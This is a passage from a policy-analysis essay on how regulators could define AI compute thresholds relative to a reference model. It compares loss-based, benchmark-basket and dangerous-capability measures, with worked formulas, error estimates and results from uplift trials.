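The difference between the targets mattered in practice in March 2026, when nanochat switched its training text from FineWeb-Edu to ClimbMix. The record fell from 2.76 hours to 2.02, the largest drop on the leaderboard up to then. nanochat allows such a change, although the speedrun does not. The project warns that its loss figures from before and after the switch are not comparable, because the text used to measure loss also changed. CORE was the only measure that still linked the new model to GPT-2.

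CORE is much noisier, however. Karpathy ran the same ClimbMix training command seven times, and the scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268. Three runs missed the GPT-2 target and four passed it, and the average was just above the target. If this test had decided whether a legal duty applied to each model, the outcome would have depended on chance. Karpathy calls loss the smoother guide as long as the dataset stays the same, and nanochat contestants are asked to report it in bits per byte alongside CORE.

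Even comparisons of loss need a margin for random variation. In a 2026 contest, OpenAI required a new record to beat the previous one by about 0.007 bits per byte, with enough repeated runs to show that the improvement was unlikely to be due to chance.

Both leaderboards record time, whereas a compute threshold counts operations. This makes little difference for the speedrun. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a post from the team behind *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimated the FLOP in each record run and attributed all but a factor of about 1.1 of the speedup to doing fewer operations. In nanochat, however, the second record used less precise arithmetic, which made each training step slightly worse but much faster. A developer who did that could save time and money without using fewer FLOP.

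### Estimates of the yearly fall

Ho and colleagues produced the best-known loss-based estimate of algorithmic progress. They collected results for about 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, all measured on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. They added a time term to the scaling law, as if each year multiplied a developer's parameters and data by a constant factor. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, which is equivalent to a 2.8-fold fall each year.

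The figure became standard in policy writing, but it describes research up to 2023 and depends on an assumption that later work has undermined. In the model, a better method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which methods changed the slope of the curve, and these predicted the data almost as well. Gundlach and colleagues cite another objection, from Parker Whitfill, that developers with better methods also tended to have more compute. A statistical estimate of the gains from methods can therefore include gains that came from compute, and the true figure might be about ten times smaller.

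Other estimates are close to 8 months, including one of 6 and one of 7½. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the agreement is a coincidence, because the 7½-month figure is about the cost of running models and the others are about training them.

The speedrun gives a more direct measurement, since every record comes with its code. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by March 2026 and a 31-fold reduction in training time in under two years. That pace is a poor measure of discovery, because much of the early progress came from catching up with published research. METR classified each record by the source of its main idea and found that imported techniques accounted for a factor of 6.7, adapted ones for 3.0, and ideas invented for the speedrun for 1.6.

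*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* therefore spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2 and gets a 1.6-fold fall in FLOP each year, with data and model size held fixed. A rough allowance for better data and better use of it raises this to about 2.2-fold. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's figure for nanochat, a 600-fold fall in cost over seven years, or 2.5-fold a year, but part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware.

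### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the estimate by Ho and colleagues implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023, and tried to find which inventions produced it. They trained small models with and without particular improvements and compared the compute needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements saved little compute, and their savings overlapped. Four changes to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, should have cut compute by a factor of 3.4 if their separate effects multiplied, but together they cut it by a factor of 1.3.

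The team then trained a series of modern Transformers and a series of LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced, at increasing sizes. All of them learned from the same web text with the same tokenizer. In this experiment, the team measured the 6.3-fold and 26-fold gaps that Epoch AI reported, at losses of 5.3 and 4.4 respectively. The fitted curves have exponents of 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. If those trends continue, every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

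The other big gain came from dividing compute better between model size and data. OpenAI researchers recommended one division in 2020, and DeepMind's Chinchilla paper corrected it in 2022. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for how much compute the correction saves compared with following the 2020 advice at every scale. The savings are a factor of about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 7 at 10^23 and 130 at 10^26.

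They conclude that these two changes account for 91% of the progress they can explain, measured on a logarithmic scale, out of a total gain of 21,400-fold at the 2025 level of compute. That level, taken from a trend line for notable models, is 2 × 10^23 FLOP, but the experiments stopped at around 10^18, or below 10^17 for the LSTMs. Epoch AI calls this a heroic extrapolation of five orders of magnitude and points out that the effect of scale might change with scale. The paper's own checks show how sensitive the total is to the extrapolation. For 2023, the total is 6,930-fold in the abstract and 3,360-fold in the appendix that tests its robustness. When the team changed the gap between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the appendix figure ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

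The direction of the result is better supported than its size, and the direction alone means that a regulator cannot use the same estimate of compute savings for every reference model. Gundlach and colleagues distinguish between a function, which gives the saving from new methods at every level of compute, and a multiplier, which is the value of that function at one level. The factor g that sets the threshold is a multiplier, taken at the reference model's level of compute. A reference-model rule needs only that one value, so the rule is coherent even if gains vary with scale. But if lawmakers replace the reference with a larger model, someone has to estimate the saving again.

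Measured progress also depends on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but stays at a constant factor of two when compared with ordinary Transformers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* disputes that constant, citing one study that found a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10^20. Even so, a reference model from 2026 already uses Transformers and divides its compute well. These two changes account for most of the measured progress since 2012 and cannot lower the model's threshold again, so projecting the historical rate forward assumes that comparable discoveries are still to come.

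A proposed international agreement that would limit training runs to 10^24 FLOP assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. Forethought concludes that if much of that fall came from scaling up, a cap that stops scaling would also slow the fall, and so would last longer than its designers expected. This applies only weakly to a threshold that adds reporting duties, because developers can still build larger models above it.

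The table applies the estimates to a reference of 10^26 FLOP, assuming that each rate holds for two years.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Threshold after two years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, published models, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 1.25 × 10^25 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, along the historical growth in compute | 2.2-fold | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, fixed data and model size | 1.6-fold | 3.9 × 10^25 |
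| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, with better data | 2.2-fold | 2.1 × 10^25 |

### Equal loss, unequal ability

nanochat's fourth and fifth records are almost a controlled test of whether equal loss means equal ability. Both models trained on ClimbMix with nearly the same command, and their losses were 0.71854 and 0.71808 bits per byte, a difference of less than a tenth of a percent. Their average CORE scores were 0.257 and 0.269. These are averages over seven and five runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The changes in the fifth record came from an automated research system. Karpathy could have shortened the training further and still beaten GPT-2's score, but held back because the loss would then have risen above the previous record's.

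Loss and test scores can even rank models in opposite orders. In the Dwarkesh Podcast experiments at 10^19 FLOP, a recipe called NeoX scored below the GPT-2 recipe on the ten tests but had lower loss on held-out educational web text. The study suggests that noise in the tests may be responsible. Both examples come from very small models, and neither gap is large.

Post-training, which is everything a developer does to a model after pretraining, creates much larger gaps, like the one between GPT-4o and o3. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. A regulator cannot fix this by measuring the finished model's loss, because post-training teaches a model to solve problems and answer questions in a particular manner, which can make it far more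 useful but worse at predicting ordinary web text.

As a partial remedy, Anthropic's October 2024 policy kept the fourfold interval in effective compute but also required a new assessment after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation. A legal threshold could include a similar requirement, though the length of the interval would be a guess about how fast post-training improves.

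Loss may still work as a test for base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. The base model limits what post-training can achieve, at least to some degree. Reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. Forethought also cites evidence that small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. If a rule counts only pretraining compute, as Heim and Koessler prefer, the regulator could therefore use loss to adjust for better pretraining and use a different test for post-training. The regulator would need access to the base model and the probabilities it assigns to each token, and developers rarely give the public this access.

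Such a rule would set its threshold too high if lawmakers care about what finished models can do. Epoch AI's best guess is that the total training compute needed for a given capability, including gains from post-training, falls about tenfold a year, with a range of 2-fold to 50-fold. At tenfold a year, a reference model trained with 10^26 FLOP gives a threshold of 10^24 FLOP after two years, less than a tenth of the lowest figure in the table. A developer using 5 × 10^24 FLOP could match the reference model in practice, but the rule would not cover that developer because its base model still predicted text less well.

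## Equal score on a basket of benchmarks

A rule based on benchmark scores could cover that developer, because benchmarks test the finished model, so gains from post-training count in full. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, and a benchmark basket combines the scores from several benchmarks into one number. A regulator doesn't need the base model or its token probabilities, and anyone with access to both models can run public tests on them. Epoch AI also publishes the code for its index, so developers can repeat the calculation if they dispute a score. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose this kind of measure for its export rule but never named the benchmarks.

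A combined score is also more informative than most single tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared its combined scores with models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. The combined scores predicted time horizons with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.

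A consumer price index works similarly. Statisticians price a fixed basket of goods, weight each item by its share of household spending, and report how the total cost changes. A reference-model rule fixes the reference's score and reports how the training compute needed to reach it changes. But a regulator has no equivalent of spending data to show how much coding should count relative to chemistry. When goods disappear from shops, statisticians price the old and new baskets side by side for a while to join the two series, but benchmarks go out of date much faster than most goods.

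### A weighted average

The simplest way to score a basket of benchmarks is to average the results. One of the best-known averages is the Intelligence Index, run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the November 2026 version combines nine evaluations in four categories, weighted at 25% each: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. The heaviest single tests, at 15% each, include sets of long business projects and of code changes to real software. The company runs every model itself under standard conditions.

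A court could follow this calculation, and everyone can see the weights and dispute them. But the average counts every point on a given test equally. A model that gains 10 points on a test with a 15% weight gains 1.5 points on the index, whether it went from 20 to 30 or from 85 to 95, even though the second gain may be much harder to achieve.

Not all nine results are simple percentages. For the business projects, judges compare pairs of answers, and Artificial Analysis turns the results into a rating like those used in chess. It sets GPT-5.5 on medium effort at 1,000, then subtracts 500 from each rating and divides by 2,000, so GPT-5.5 on that setting gets a quarter of the available marks. The company says it may change those numbers as models improve.

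An average also requires running every model on every test, which is a problem for a reference-model rule because the reference model gets older while the tests keep changing.

### One scale for different tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this requirement by estimating how hard each test is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, written by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, sets out the model behind it:

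```
score = σ( slope × (capability − difficulty) )        with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))
```

- The score is the share of a benchmark that a model gets right, from 0 to 1.
- Capability is a single number for each model.
- Difficulty is a single number for each benchmark, the capability at which a model scores 50%.
- The slope describes how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability.
- σ is an S-shaped curve, flat near 0 and 1 and steepest in the middle.

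The team had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. It left out models with three or fewer results. It then searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced all the scores at once. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would not change the predicted scores, so the team fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

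Two models that never took the same test can be compared through a third model. Suppose an old model has taken only test X, a new model has taken only test Y, and both tests have a slope of 1. The old model scores 50% on X, so its capability equals X's difficulty. A third model took both tests and scored 73% on X and 27% on Y. On this curve, those scores place it one unit above X's difficulty and one unit below Y's, so Y is two units harder than X. The new model scores 50% on Y, so it is two units more capable than the old one. In practice, many models connect each pair of tests, and the fit averages over them.

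GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65 in the paper's units. Epoch AI rescales these units for its public index, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one of the paper's units equals somewhere between 24 and 29 points. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the top scores in September 2026 as 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

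Summarising each model with one number is a strong simplification, and highly specialised models can score low despite being very capable in their field. But it works reasonably well for general models. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted curve predicted results with an average R² of 0.81.

The index has no stated weights, but it still weights some abilities more than others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that if someone split a benchmark into two similar halves, its questions would count twice. The paper's collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, because people have built many tests of them. A legislature that adopted the index would also adopt that emphasis, without voting on it separately.

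### From a score to a threshold

To turn a score into a compute threshold, a regulator needs to know how capability grows with compute. The paper assumes a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

```
capability = k × log10(compute) + b
```

Here k is the capability gained from ten times as much compute, and b stands for the quality of the training methods. Better methods raise b. Solving for compute at the reference score R minus the margin m gives the threshold:

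```
T = 10^( (R − m − b) / k )
```

If the regulator's figure for R is too high by d, the threshold is too high by a factor of 10^(d/k). A margin of m divides the threshold by 10^(m/k).

As an invented example, suppose k is 10 points, b is −100 and R is 150. With no margin, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. If the reference model's true score is 148, the correct threshold is 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so an error of just over 1% in the score makes the threshold almost 60% too high. A margin of 3 points would halve the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

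That value of k is realistic. The paper's estimate is equivalent to 0.387 units per tenfold increase in compute, or roughly 9 to 11 points on the public index. The paper gives the figure as 0.168 because it uses natural logarithms. At that rate, the two-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 corresponds to about a 1.6-fold difference in compute. When the paper came out, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, which most users would call close. Using the best of the ten rather than the weakest as the reference would have roughly tripled the threshold.

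### When two scores count as a match

The US government already compares models on a scale of this kind. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, fits a similar curve to individual questions, without a separate slope for each test. CAISI gives equal weight to five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task.

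In May, CAISI (2026) gave the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800, plus or minus 28, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini a score of 749, plus or minus 46, and called the two scores similar. If the errors are independent, the 95% range for the difference runs from about −3 to 105 points, which barely includes zero, the value if the models were equal. CAISI also judged that DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, released eight months earlier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, found that the model's overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. A reference-model rule would need findings like these, but CAISI gives no margin that defines "similar", and its use of the word creates no legal duty.

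When scores are close, the legal outcome would depend on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the invented reference score is again 150, with no margin, and a candidate scores 148 with a 95% range of 145 to 151. The range includes scores both above and below 150, so whoever has to prove their case fails. If the regulator must prove that the candidate is at least as capable as the reference, the candidate is free of the duties. If the developer must prove that its model is less capable, the duties apply. A developer benefits from a short, noisy test unless it bears the burden, which gives it a reason to pay for a longer, more precise one.

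Scores are much more precise on longer benchmarks. On a pass-or-fail test of 41 questions, a model that gets half of them right has a 95% range of about 15 percentage points either way. With 1,000 questions, the range shrinks to about 3 points either way. When CAISI assessed the cyber abilities of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, it had results from only one benchmark, with 41 tasks, and it reported a wider range for that model than for the others.

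A regulator could instead use the best estimate and set the margin to allow for chance. With no margin, a candidate exactly as capable as the reference would fall short about half the time, as three of Karpathy's seven identical nanochat runs did. In the invented example, a margin of 2.5 points would raise such a candidate's chance of counting as a match to about 95%. But it would also cut the compute threshold by 44%, to 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and cover developers whose models are weaker than the reference.

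*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change to Epoch AI's index that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. This suits a match rule because a legislature could state the burden of proof as a probability, for example by presuming a match when a candidate is more likely than not to be as capable as the reference.

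The choice of tests can matter more than chance, and none of this accounts for it. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected for its own report, its model was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. On CAISI's suite, it was eight months behind. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the best models gain 0.55 units a year, so this six-month disagreement equals about 0.28 units, or a fivefold difference in the threshold. CAISI committed to its suite before seeing the results, and a regulator would have to do the same.

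### Scores expressed as compute

*Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) expresses capability in units of compute. It reduces the benchmark results of many public models to a few underlying dimensions. Within a family of models trained in the same way, scores on these dimensions rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. Any model's capability can then be stated as the compute that a model from a reference family, such as Meta's Llama 2, would have needed to do equally well.

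This is effective compute measured by benchmarks instead of loss. A law could set a permanent threshold in Llama 2 equivalents, and better methods would raise each new model's score on that scale. But the result depends heavily on which model family defines the scale. The paper's figures for k imply that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 equals a 190-fold increase in compute for the Llama 2 family and a roughly 6,000-fold increase for Llama 3.1. Both figures also require extrapolating well beyond the capability of the family's largest model.

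### How fast the threshold would fall

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* faces the same difficulty when it estimates algorithmic progress. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, it looked for model families whose members shared a recipe and differed only in compute. It found enough data for three families (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1) with four models in each, so its value of k is based on 12 models from a single company.

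Using k, the team calculated b for each model at the frontier of capability and found that it rose by 0.297 units a year. Dividing that by k (0.387) gives an exponent of 0.77, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. The range is very wide, from no fall to a 50-fold one. Using Llama 2 alone gives a 4-fold fall, and using Llama 3.1 alone gives a 20-fold one. The team distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to discard it.

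As a check, the team also estimated the fall in compute directly. It grouped models into overlapping bands of capability, each 0.3 units wide. In each band it took the first model, then every later one that used less compute than any before it, and fitted a line through them. The yearly fall ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold across ten bands, with a median of about 10-fold. The team considers this method quite unreliable. One reason is that each band allows a wide margin. At the paper's average k, a model at the top needs about six times as much compute as one at the bottom with no change in methods. Another is that short intervals can produce extreme yearly rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute, which extrapolates to a 244-million-fold fall over a year.

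The table applies the estimates to a reference that took 10^26 FLOP, as the earlier table did for loss.

| Estimate in the paper | Yearly fall in compute | Threshold after two years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Main method, central value | 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Main method, lowest value | none | 10^26 |
| Main method, highest value | 50-fold | 4 × 10^22 |
| k taken from all models with known compute | 2.7-fold | 1.4 × 10^25 |
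| Regression on compute and release date | 20-fold | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| Direct check, median | 10-fold | 10^24 |

The central value is about twice the 2.8-fold yearly fall that Ho and colleagues found using loss. Some of the difference may come from post-training, which benchmarks measure and loss does not, but the uncertainty in k is large enough to explain all of it. A regulator could reduce that uncertainty by requiring developers to report scores for smaller models trained with the same recipe as their largest model.

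It would also have to specify how to treat distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a stronger model. The team left them out of its main estimate because their own training compute may not reflect all the compute that went into them. A law could instead count the compute used to generate the training data, as the export rule sometimes did.

### Saturation

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models all score too high for the results to separate them. The LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a trade-off in designing a 1,000-question test. If the questions are all about equally hard, the test is precise for models near that level but nearly useless for others. Using questions that range from easy to hard covers more models, but the results are noisier because there are few questions at any one level.

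The S-shaped curve shows how much precision is lost. The table below assumes one test with 1,000 independent questions and a slope of 1, and uses the paper's average k.

| Score on the test | Approximate 95% error in capability (units) | Possible error in the threshold, either way |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±0.12 | 2.1-fold |
| 80% | ±0.15 | 2.5-fold |
| 95% | ±0.28 | 5.4-fold |
| 99% | ±0.62 | 41-fold |

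A basket with many tests has smaller errors than these, but only if some of its tests are still hard for the models being compared. CAISI's three mathematics tests, for example, were saturated. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored within 3 percentage points of each other on all of them, although GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher overall and led by 78% to 44% on PortBench, a private software test.

Taken literally, a perfect score implies infinite capability, because the curve approaches 100% but never reaches it. A statistician can replace the perfect score with a slightly lower figure, but the result depends on which figure is chosen. On a test with a slope of 1, 99% is 4.6 units above the test's difficulty and 99.9% is 6.9 units above it. That 2.3-unit difference is more than twice the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Including other tests in the basket reduces the effect, but *Epoch's newly Bayesian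 ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) reports that the choice of replacement still affects the index.

### Revision

The remedy for saturation is to replace old tests with harder ones, and Artificial Analysis does this often. Its Intelligence Index went through nine versions between January and November 2026. By October the company had removed, replaced or altered every test in the January version.

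| Version | Date | Scores of leading models |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | September to December 2025 | Up to 73 |
| 4.0 | January 2026 | 50 or below |
| 4.1.1 | August 2026 | Claude Opus 5: 63 |
| 4.3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1: 53 |

Scores fell in January because of the new tests, which VentureBeat describes as a deliberate attempt to restore room for improvement. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) mainly changed the AI models that grade answers, and scores rose slightly although the models being graded had not changed. It had replaced several tests again by the time it published the September figures.

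Suppose a law written in autumn 2025 had defined a match as a score of 60. It would have covered the leading models that year and none of them in January. It would have covered Claude Opus 5 in August, but not GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 in September. The equivalent compute threshold would have jumped up and down for reasons unrelated to training methods.

Freezing the January basket would stop the jumps, but the tests would saturate. A better rule would name a reference model instead of a number and retest that model on each new version of the basket. The reference model would then have to remain available for testing, which is not guaranteed. Raschka (2026), who keeps a public gallery of model results, lists a model as "N/A" if it has no published total on version 5.0, even if it had one on the previous version. A law could require the developer to preserve the reference model and give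 the regulator access to it. Even then, a harder basket could change which candidates match, because two models with equal totals on the old tests may differ on the new ones.

Epoch AI's index handles new tests more smoothly, because models that took both old and new tests link the two. But it refits all scores together, and Epoch AI warns that a model's score may shift slightly even if its own results have not changed. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September. In November, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. Suppose Astra were the reference and a refit between those dates had raised its score by three points. A law that had copied the September score would then treat a model three points below Astra as its equal, and would set its compute threshold at about half the right level. Comparing the new model and the reference within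 the same fit avoids this error.

A private company or research group could therefore change a legal threshold by updating its website, so governments have a good reason to run their own baskets. The National Institute of Standards and Technology may be preparing to do this. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the platform will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Secret questions are harder to train on, but they weaken one of the main arguments for a basket, because a developer that disputes its score cannot rerun the test. A regulator could publish each set of questions after retiring it, so that outsiders could at least check past decisions.

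## Equal dangerous capability

A combined benchmark score counts a gain in mathematics towards a match, although nobody proposes to regulate AI models for being good at mathematics. Lawmakers set compute thresholds largely because they fear severe harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a cyberattack on a power grid. If that is the purpose, two models are equivalent when they give people the same help towards such harm, regardless of their other scores. A candidate that gives as much help with a weapon as the reference model should count as a match even if it writes worse code, and better code should not make up for a lack of such help. This definition would also answer Governor Newsom's objection to SB 1047, because it covers small, specialised models that are dangerous in one field.

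A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether a model can give material help with severe harm.

### Compute, capability and risk

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish three kinds of threshold. A compute threshold counts training operations and works as a first filter. A capability threshold specifies an ability at which a developer must add safety measures, and Koessler et al. consider it the best trigger for those measures at present. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm itself. Such a threshold might prohibit a model from raising the chance of a certain amount of criminal damage by more than a set number of percentage points. American aviation rules have a limit of this kind, under which failures that prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

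Risk thresholds are the most principled of the three, but nobody can yet estimate AI risks well enough to rely on them. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base most decisions on those capability thresholds.

Two models with equal dangerous capability can pose different risks, because risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how well society has prepared, and what safeguards the developer has added. A model that anyone can download is riskier than an equally capable one behind filters that block dangerous requests. A compute threshold can reasonably ignore safeguards and release, because it applies before training, when the developer may not have decided on either. But testers then have to switch the safeguards off, or a well-guarded candidate will look less capable than it is.

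Koessler and colleagues also warn that capability thresholds set without considering risk may allow more risk in one domain than in another. Thresholds based on a reference model have this problem because they set the level in every domain at whatever that model could do. Matching the model in biology might be far more dangerous than matching it in cyberattack.

### Three kinds of test

Expert question sets are the cheapest tests. Specialists write difficult problems in their field, and the model's score is the share it gets right. A candidate matches unless it scores below the reference by more than the margin. Companies used to rule out danger by showing that their models did worse than experts on these questions. That argument stopped working in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). Once both models score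 near the top, they will match on a question set whether or not they are equally dangerous.

In an agent task, the model gets tools and works by itself towards a goal, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw. The new model matches the reference model if it completes the same share of tasks. These tasks are closer to real misuse, though they still leave out the person the model would be helping.

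Controlled trials test a model together with the people using it. Researchers randomly assign participants to different kinds of assistance and compare how well they do. For two models to match, people using the candidate would have to do about as well as people using the reference. Most trials so far have compared people using a model with people using none, which measures how much the model helps but not whether it matches another model.

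A regulator would also need tests that work across companies. *FUSE* (2026) finds that existing dangerous-capability tests are specific to one developer, cover a single capability, or produce separate results that do not combine into one profile.

### Trials with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published laboratory trial, which took place in the summer of 2025. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of tasks that stood in for dangerous work with viruses. They worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off.

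Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

The difference in completion was not statistically significant, but this does not show that the two groups were equal. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. If a law treated "no significant difference" as a match, the smallest trials would produce matches most easily. A regulator could not have relied on expert forecasts instead, because specialists and experienced forecasters had wrongly predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would finish.

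A study of computer-based tasks found a much larger benefit from models of the same generation. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of questions and agent tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet, with a 95% range of 2.63 to 6.87. The laboratory trial's range ends at 2.62, just below the bottom of this one. The two ratios don't contradict each other, because they measure different kinds of success, but a regulator would judge these models very differently depending on which study they read.

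Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. Testing a model directly on a question set can therefore overstate what a novice gets from it, though it may be a fairer guide to what a skilled user could get.

The laboratory result was weak partly because the models often gave wrong advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reread the participants' conversations and notebooks and found many mistakes by the models, some of which 2026 models no longer make. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as making the right choices in one planning step, but only 29 had started the hands-on work with a plan that could succeed, and 12 of those succeeded.

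Results like these also go out of date because people get better at using AI. If a candidate tested in 2027 beats the reference's result from 2025, some of the gain may come from the users' greater skill. A fair comparison tests both models in the same trial, with participants drawn from the same group.

### Comparing two models directly

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot with that design. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of working time to speed up a program for fine-tuning models. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This ratio shows how far apart the models are, and it would be about 1 for two equal models. The task is unrelated to weapons, but the same design could use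 a harmless stand-in task from biology or computer security.

Recruiting enough participants is a problem. Suppose 30% of people succeed at a task with either of two models, and a regulator accepts a shortfall of less than 10 percentage points as a match. The regulator would need about 260 people for each model to have an 80% chance of confirming the match and no more than a 5% chance of declaring one if the candidate is really 10 points worse. The total of 520 is more than three times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited.

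Their trial cost $1.9 million and took four people over a year, according to METR, and developers released four new frontier models while it was under way. METR does not think money is the main obstacle. It estimates that two leading biology question sets cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million, and says that adding another model to a trial is easy once the participants are there. It proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether the cheaper tests can be trusted. That timetable could suit a periodic test that sets one compute number for everyone, but not a model-by-model test, because a developer would wait months for each answer.

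Anthropic already compares new models with named older ones, using cheaper evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the report on testing that it published with the model, makes these comparisons with Claude Mythos 5.1:

| Domain | Opus 5.5 compared with Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Differed only modestly |
| Cyberattack | Equal or better on every test reported |
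| AI research | Equal or slightly better |
| Covert influence campaigns | Slightly weaker, in a version with reduced safety training |

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same biological safeguards it used for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. A reference-model rule would need similar comparisons, but with numbers instead of "modestly" and "slightly".

### From a dangerous level to a compute number

To get a threshold for one domain, a regulator could look for the model that reaches the reference's level with the least training compute:

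```
T_d = min { C_i : D_i ≥ R_d − m_d }
```

- T_d is the threshold for domain d, in FLOP.
- C_i is the training compute of model i.
- D_i is model i's result on the tests for that domain.
- R_d is the reference model's result on the same tests.
- m_d is the margin for that domain.

On a pass-or-fail test, model i qualifies if it passes the level that the reference passed. Here is an invented set of results:

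| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Reaches the reference in biology | Reaches the reference in cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10^26 | yes | yes |
| General model A | 4 × 10^25 | yes | yes |
| General model B | 2 × 10^25 | no | yes |
| General model C | 8 × 10^24 | no | no |
| Specialised biology model | 3 × 10^23 | yes | no |

The formula gives 3 × 10^23 FLOP for biology and 2 × 10^25 FLOP for cyberattack. If the regulator applied the lower threshold to all models, it would cover model C, which reaches neither capability level. Separate thresholds for each domain would not fully solve this, because C used far more compute than the specialised model, so its developer would still have the duties for biology.

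The regulator could treat specialised models as a separate class. The biology threshold for general models would then be 4 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer planning a general model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have duties for cyberattack but not for biology.

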